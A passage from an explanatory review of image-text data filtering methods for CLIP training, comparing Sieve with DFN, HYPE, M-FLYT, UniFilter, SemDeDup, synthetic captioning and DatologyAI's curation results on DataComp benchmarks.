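| Sieve+CLIPScore | No | 30.3 | 27.8 | 35.4 |
| HYPE, top 20% | No | 33.8 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| NegCLIPLoss | No | 33.3 | 25.1 | 35.2 |
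| DFN, public version | No | 34.2 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| DFN | Yes | 36.7 | 28.0 | 36.4 |
| HYPE+DFN+NegCLIPLoss | Yes | 38.1 | 28.4 | 37.8 |
| M-FLYT | No | 35.9 | 31.0 | 37.1 |
| M-FLYT with soft cap sampling | No | 40.1 | 29.2 | 37.5 |

Like Sieve, DFN is based on the idea that a filter should learn from clean data. It calculates the same cosine as CLIPScore, but with a CLIP model trained on cleaner data. The model was trained on 357 million private, human-verified pairs, about 25 times as many as BLIP was, and was then fine-tuned on the training sets of ImageNet, MSCOCO and Flickr30k.

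The public version of DFN allows a rough comparison of the two designs. It was trained on Conceptual 12M, which also makes up most of BLIP's training data, though it started from OpenAI's CLIP. Before DFN is fine-tuned, a model trained on the data it selects scores 29.7 on ImageNet and 33.3 on average, so Sieve matches it on ImageNet and is about a point ahead on average. Fine-tuning DFN adds 4.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on average.

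HYPE also checks whether the image and the text are specific enough to be useful. The alt-text "Picture" fits any photograph, for example, so it teaches a model very little. HYPE uses vectors in a hyperbolic (curved) space, where general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out. Its score is a sum of five terms:

$$f_{\text{HYPE}}=\epsilon_i+\epsilon_t-d+\cos\theta+c.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_t$ measure how specific the image and the text are, $d$ is the distance between them in the curved space, and $\cos\theta$ is the ordinary CLIPScore. The last term, $c$, is 10 for images in the clusters near ImageNet and 0 for all others. The other terms are so much smaller that ImageNet-like images always rank first. Without $c$, ImageNet accuracy falls from 33.8 to 32.2, but the average rises from 34.3 to 34.9.

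NegCLIPLoss adjusts CLIPScore for how similar the image and the text are to the other examples in a batch. A travel headline that fits thousands of hotel room photos would presumably get a lower score, so NegCLIPLoss may catch some of the same false positives that Sieve does, without using a captioner.

FLYT, the method in *Filter Like You Test*, learns which pairs are useful for training. A scoring model assigns a weight to each pair in a batch, and a CLIP model takes one training step on the weighted batch. FLYT then measures the updated CLIP model's loss on ImageNet's training set and adjusts the scoring model to reduce that loss. M-FLYT uses the same procedure to learn a weighted sum of twelve existing scores. Soft cap sampling draws training pairs at random, favouring those with high scores, and lowers a pair's score each time it draws that pair. Some pairs appear up to 56 times, while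 training on Sieve's selection uses each pair about five times.

M-FLYT with soft cap sampling scores 40.1 on ImageNet and 37.5 on average, against 30.3 and 35.4 for Sieve+CLIPScore. The gap is much larger on ImageNet partly because HYPE, DFN and FLYT all use ImageNet's training images and Sieve doesn't. Soft cap sampling alone adds 4.2 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on average.

Sieve+CLIPScore has a slightly higher average score than HYPE, NegCLIPLoss and the public DFN. That lead is fragile, since *Filter Like You Test* also reports a run in which NegCLIPLoss with an extra filter for similarity to ImageNet averages 36.3. In retrieval, Sieve alone still matches or beats every other filter in the table except M-FLYT.

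M-FLYT's twelve scores don't include Sieve, although the paper cites it. None of them uses generated captions, so Sieve might add something new. Even weak filters helped M-FLYT. Two simple classifiers averaged only 29.4 and 30.8 on their own, but leaving both out lowered M-FLYT's average by 1.6 points, more than leaving out any other group of scores.

A multimodal language model can also grade each pair directly. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model called UniFilter to do this. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the training captions for web images at four levels of quality. The worst were unrelated to the image, the second best had a single error, and the best were accurate and detailed. UniFilter processes 130 pairs a second, about as many as CLIPScore on the same hardware, so it avoids the extra computation Sieve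 needs for captioning. On the medium pool, it averages 34.3, against 31.5 for CLIPScore and 34.5 for DFN in the same tests.

### Dead links and shrinking pools

UniFilter improves on CLIPScore by 2.8 points, about the same as Sieve+CLIPScore's 2.6. UniFilter's average is lower, at 34.3 compared with 35.4, but Wang and colleagues had fewer images to choose from because 22.3% of the medium pool's links no longer worked by June 2024. CLIPScore averages 31.5 on the remaining images, compared with 32.8 in DataComp's original results.

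The results for DFN vary just as much between papers:

| Who trained on DFN's selection | Pairs available in the pool | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| DFN's developers | 128M | 37.3 |
| *Filter Like You Test* | 119M | 36.4 |
| *HYPE* | 115.6M | 37.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 99.6M | 34.5 |

The smallest pool gives the lowest average score, but *HYPE* has a higher average than *Filter Like You Test* with slightly fewer images, so lost images don't fully explain the differences in score. Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, and a gap of a point or less is weak evidence that one filter is better. Most of the gaps between Sieve+CLIPScore and the other public filters are that small. Comparing each filter's gain over CLIPScore within the same paper is safer, though that gain may also depend on which images were still available.

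### Filtering without a pretrained model, and with AI agents

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* raises a more basic objection to filters such as CLIPScore. Filtering with a pretrained model mixes data selection with distillation, the transfer of knowledge from one model to another. A model trained on the filtered data may do better because the data is cleaner, or because the selection passes on what the pretrained model had learned from other data.

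The objection also applies to Sieve, which relies on what BLIP and the sentence encoder learned from other data. The fused score also relies on what OpenAI's CLIP learned. This reliance on other data matters for any claim that filtering makes training more efficient, but not to a developer who only wants the best model.

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* tests filtering without outside help by first training a CLIP model on the unfiltered small pool. That model selects the top 30% of pairs for training a second model, which selects the data for a third, and so on. The average rises from 13.5 for the first model to 15.6 for the fourth, almost the same as the 15.8 from filtering with OpenAI's CLIP. This suggests that filtering needs little outside knowledge on this pool. But the iterative process uses compute inefficiently, because a single run on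 unfiltered data with as much training as all four models combined averages 18.4.

The paper's main method, Self-Filtering, therefore trains one model continuously. At regular intervals, the model scores the whole pool and doubles the weight of the best pairs, without discarding the rest. With eight times the standard amount of training, Self-Filtering averages 19.2 to 19.5, against 19.0 without filtering, a difference within the noise. Training only on CLIPScore's top 30%, where the model sees each pair about 30 times, gives 17.3, which is worse than not filtering. Sieve keeps an even smaller share of the pool, so its advantage might also disappear in longer training, which DataComp's standard budget doesn't test.

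AI agents can also design filters. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents inspect a dataset, write a selection script, see the benchmark scores and try again, usually ten times. On DataComp's small pool, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 averaged 16.6, against 14.7 for CLIPScore. This gain of 1.9 points is larger than Sieve+CLIPScore's gain of 0.7 points on the same pool. However, the agent could adjust its script to the test scores, and Kang and colleagues count the best attempt in each session, so some of the gain may be overfitting.

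The agent's 16.6 is also below the 17.3 that DataComp originally reported for CLIPScore on this pool. The unfiltered results in the two papers are almost the same (13.4 and 13.2), so the difference comes from either the filtering or the images that were left to filter.

In their main experiments, on instruction tuning rather than CLIP, Kang and colleagues found that agents mostly adjusted details such as the share of data from each source. Only 27% of Claude Code's attempts tried a new type of strategy. When it was told to adapt a published method in each attempt, this rose to 67% and its best result improved.

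## Sieve's place in Morcos's work on data curation

At Meta, Morcos worked on several methods for choosing training data, including Sieve. They are based on the idea that much of a large dataset is of little use because it repeats what a model has already learned or teaches it something false. If so, developers could get better models by choosing data well instead of just collecting more.

### Power laws and pruning

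As a model gets more training examples, its test error usually falls as a power law:

$$\text{error}\propto P^{-\nu},$$

where $P$ is the number of examples. The exponent $\nu$ is often small. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, give the example of a large language model with $\nu=0.095$. Ten times as much data lowers its loss by only about 20%, and halving the loss would take roughly 1,500 times as much. Morcos, a joint senior author of the paper, and the other authors call power-law scaling "extremely weak and unsustainable".

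They argue that pruning could make the error fall exponentially instead, so that each fixed amount of added data cuts it by the same factor. Their theory uses a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" is trained on them to recover the teacher's boundary. Points are harder to classify the closer they are to the boundary. With random points, the error falls only as $1/P$, because most new points are far from the boundary and the student learns little from them. Hard points are more informative, so a student that trains only on them can learn faster.

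The fraction of data to keep has to shrink as the pool grows. Otherwise, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the power law. In a small pool, keeping the hard examples does worse than choosing at random. It is better to keep the easy ones, because the student can learn from them roughly where the boundary is.

The theory also depends on a good pruning score. Sorscher and colleagues rank the points with a second student, whose boundary is tilted away from the teacher's. With no tilt, harsher pruning keeps helping as the pool grows, but any tilt eventually brings back the power law. At 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%.

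Sorscher and colleagues then trained image classifiers on pruned versions of three labelled datasets, CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. On all three, the error fell faster than a power law. But most of the existing scores they compared worked poorly on ImageNet, and the best ones needed labels and a lot of computation. Their own score, which needs less computation, groups images into clusters and treats those near the centre of their cluster as easy. It let them discard about 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy, which is useful but much less than the theory predicts.

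*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes the larger claim. It argues that score-based pruning generally can't beat the power law when it keeps 30% of the data or less, because performance drops significantly. The theory predicts the biggest benefits in that range. Sieve keeps about 20% of DataComp's medium pool and averages almost 9 points more than no filtering. This doesn't settle the dispute, because raw web data contains many bad pairs, and removing them can help even if pruning clean data as heavily would not.

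Bad pairs also complicate the advice to keep hard examples. The perceptron theory assumes that every label is correct, but a web pair may be hard for a model because its text is wrong. A filter that kept the hardest pairs would therefore keep mismatched ones, so web data needs cleaning before this kind of pruning makes sense.

### Duplicates, redundant images and mismatched pairs

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, list four kinds of data that a developer might remove:

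- perceptual duplicates, which look identical to a person;
- semantic duplicates, such as two crops of the same photograph;
- semantically redundant data, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks;
- misleading data, which makes the model worse.

SemDeDup, which Morcos co-authored, removes semantic duplicates. It converts each image to a vector with a CLIP image encoder and groups the vectors into 50,000 clusters. Within each cluster, it compares every pair of images and treats pairs above a chosen cosine similarity as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the image least similar to the cluster's centre. Comparing images only within clusters reduces the number of comparisons for 440 million images from about $1.9\times10^{17}$ to about $4.6\times10^{12}$.

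Abbas and colleagues tested this on LAION-440M, a web dataset that other filters had already cleaned. One cluster still contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another had about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Removing 37% of the dataset caused no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, and removing 50% lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The number of passes over the data stayed the same, so training on half the data took half the time.

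Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters*, go on to semantically redundant data. Morcos is the last author. Their method first removes duplicates and pairs with a low CLIPScore, then clusters the remaining images and decides how many to keep from each cluster. The complexity of cluster $j$ is

$$C_j=d_{\text{inter},j}\cdot d_{\text{intra},j},$$

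where $d_{\text{intra},j}$ is the average distance of its images from its centre, and $d_{\text{inter},j}$ is the average distance from its centre to the 20 nearest other centres. A cluster of near-identical product photos, close to other clusters of product photos, gets a low value. The cluster's target share of the final dataset is

$$P_j=\frac{e^{C_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{C_i/\tau}},$$

with $\tau=0.1$. A cluster whose complexity is 0.1 higher therefore gets about 2.7 times as many places, as long as it has enough images to fill them. Within each cluster, the method keeps the images furthest from the centre, which are the hard examples in the sense of Sorscher and colleagues.

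On LAION data, a CLIP model trained on 112 million selected pairs reached 65.4% on ImageNet, compared with 62.9% for a public model trained on the full LAION-400M dataset. Training on the smaller dataset took 27% of the compute. The paper's abstract gives a smaller gain of 1.1 points for about the same saving in compute.

Sieve deals with misleading data. The SemDeDup paper notes that it is much less clear what counts as a misleading example when training doesn't use labels. For CLIP, a mismatched image-text pair is a natural candidate, because the text acts as a label. SemDeDup ignores the text, so it can't detect such pairs and may discard the duplicate with the best description. But Sieve can't detect duplicates, because it scores each pair separately, so many copies of one well-described photograph can all get high scores.

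Concept-cluster pruning and Sieve can be compared on DataComp's medium pool:

| Filter, medium pool | Pairs kept | ImageNet | VTAB | Retrieval | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 38M | 27.3 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 32.8 |
| Deduplication, CLIPScore and concept clusters | 19M | 32.0 | 37.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Sieve+CLIPScore | 24M | 30.3 | 36.2 | 27.8 | 35.4 |

Concept-cluster pruning has the same average as Sieve+CLIPScore, although it uses no captions. It does better on ImageNet and VTAB, while Sieve+CLIPScore does better on retrieval, which depends more on accurate text. The methods remove different kinds of bad data, so combining them seems sensible, for example by using the fused score instead of CLIPScore before clustering.

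Sieve doesn't test the claim about power laws. Mahmoud and colleagues use fixed pools, each with a fixed training budget, and fit no curve of error against dataset size. They also keep nearly the same fraction of the medium and large pools, although under the theory, larger pools should be pruned more heavily. Sorscher and colleagues expected pruning to bring larger gains on larger datasets, but the fused score's lead over CLIPScore is smaller on the large pool than on the medium one. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the benchmark also switches to a different image encoder at the large scale.

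### Scoring with captions or training on them

A developer who has generated captions for a whole pool can also train on them. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, a few months before the Sieve preprint. They kept the original text for the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIPScore. For the other images, they generated captions with BLIP2 and kept the new pairs that passed the same CLIPScore cut-off. On DataComp's medium pool, this beat the benchmark's best filter by 2 points on ImageNet and 4 points on average over the 38 tasks.

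That puts the average at roughly 37, compared with 35.4 for Sieve+CLIPScore. The comparison isn't quite fair to Sieve, since changing the text goes beyond filtering, and BLIP2 was trained on far more data than Sieve's captioner. But it shows that filtering loses useful images. Sieve discards a good photograph if its alt-text is a file name, while a new caption makes the photograph usable.

The effect on retrieval was much larger. On Flickr30k and MSCOCO, the mixture of original and generated text scored 38.0, compared with 19.7 for the top 30% by CLIPScore. Training on generated captions for the whole unfiltered pool scored 41.7. BLIP2's training data included MSCOCO, which may explain some of the gain on that benchmark, but Flickr30k improved as well.

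Generated captions also helped models read digits in MNIST and SVHN, where Sieve alone does worse than CLIPScore. A model can learn about digits from a caption that mentions a number, but Sieve uses captions only to decide which existing texts to keep.

The main drawback is that generated captions are repetitive. Nguyen and colleagues found that a single BLIP2 caption usually has more words about visible things than a web text, and matches its image better. But over a large sample, the BLIP2 captions contained fewer distinct three-word sequences than the web text, and the gap grew with dataset size. They suggest this is one reason the benefit on ImageNet shrank at larger scales. Their best mixture beat DataComp's best filter by 2.5 points with a pool of 400 million pairs, but by only 1.2 points with 1.28 billion.

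Their comparison of captioners supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on MSCOCO raised its score on a standard captioning test but made its captions less varied. Training CLIP on those captions improved Flickr30k retrieval but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 28.1% to 22.7%.

Mahmoud and colleagues say this limited diversity caps what synthetic captions can achieve, and Sieve leaves the alt-text unchanged. A captioner might describe the Sphinx as "a large stone statue", and training on that caption would lose the name. Sieve keeps the name if it is in the alt-text and the pair passes the filter. Sieve must lose some diversity too. It would probably give a low score to "Italien - Ligurien", an example of uninformative web text from Nguyen and colleagues.

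### From Sieve to DatologyAI

Morcos later co-founded DatologyAI with Bogdan Gaza and Matthew Leavitt and is its chief executive. The company describes good curation, including synthetic data, as "the single most impactful lever to improve model performance". It sells curation, so this is a sales pitch as well as a research view.

DatologyAI's *Technical Deep-Dive*, from November 2024, describes the company's system for curating image-text data. After the system removes exact duplicates, model-based filters score the pairs, and embedding-based methods use the distances between vectors to find duplicates and redundant data, much as SemDeDup and concept-cluster pruning do. Another component finds data that resembles the intended task, and a vision-language model writes new captions for some of the images.

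DatologyAI cites Sieve only in a list of examples of filtering with existing models. It doesn't say that it uses Sieve, and it likens its own filters to DFN. A clearer link is Amro Abbas, a core contributor to DatologyAI's system who co-wrote Sieve and was the first author of SemDeDup.

The company has one recipe for retrieval and another for classification. It compares them with the raw data and with a stronger baseline, which removes exact duplicates and keeps the top 30% by CLIPScore. These are its own figures for a pool of about one billion pairs and 5.12 billion training samples:

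| Training data | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 64.0 | 50.4 |
| Deduplication and top 30% by CLIPScore | 65.9 | 56.6 |
| DatologyAI's recipe for the task | 75.3 | 59.5 |

The gain over the stronger baseline is 9.4 points in retrieval but only 2.9 in classification. Each figure comes from a single training run. According to DatologyAI, its retrieval data matches the stronger baseline with 28.6 times fewer training samples. For classification, DatologyAI reports a factor of 2.88 in the summary and 4.5 in the main text, and doesn't explain the difference. These factors leave out the compute used for filtering and captioning.

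DatologyAI also trained models with the architecture and number of samples that DataComp uses at large scale. Its retrieval recipe scored 59.9 on the benchmark's three retrieval tasks, compared with 52.0 for Sieve alone. Its classification recipe averaged 56.7 over all 38 tasks, compared with 54.6 for Sieve+CLIPScore. DatologyAI started from a pool about a fifth smaller, which makes its results more impressive, but it also used new captions and a separate recipe for each kind of task.

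It also trained its filters on data chosen to suit the evaluation tasks, which risks the overfitting that Mahmoud and colleagues warn about. DatologyAI responds that companies usually know what they want a model to do, so they need a specialized dataset. That is reasonable for a customer with a fixed task, but it makes the benchmark gains weak evidence of how well the data would work for other tasks.

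In June 2025, DatologyAI's *CLIP Gets a Data Upgrade* reported results from a pool of 10 billion image-text pairs that the company had cut to about one billion. Its ViT-B/32 model reached 76.9% on ImageNet, against 74.0% for SigLIP2, with about a third as many training samples. Its larger models still trailed SigLIP2 in retrieval. Synthetic captions, which had previously helped only retrieval, now improved classification as well. One earlier problem was that the captions were much longer than the short phrases classification tests use for class names.

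The company's 2026 work moves from CLIP to models that answer questions about images. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, DatologyAI reports that curation raised the average score over 20 benchmarks by 11.7 points with the same architecture and training compute. Its 2-billion-parameter model came within 1.8 points of Qwen3-VL-2B, using about 87 times less compute. The gain was larger on the 11 benchmarks whose formats informed the curation (15.4 points) than on the other nine (7.2 points). Leaving out four tests of locating things in an image reduces the 15.4-point gain to 4.8.

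Filtering is only one part of that system, and it may matter less for this kind of model. *DataComp-VLM* (2026), a benchmark that draws on 160 datasets, found that changing the data mixture improved models significantly at scale, whereas filtering did not. Those datasets are probably cleaner than a raw web crawl, so a filter like Sieve would have fewer mismatched pairs to remove.
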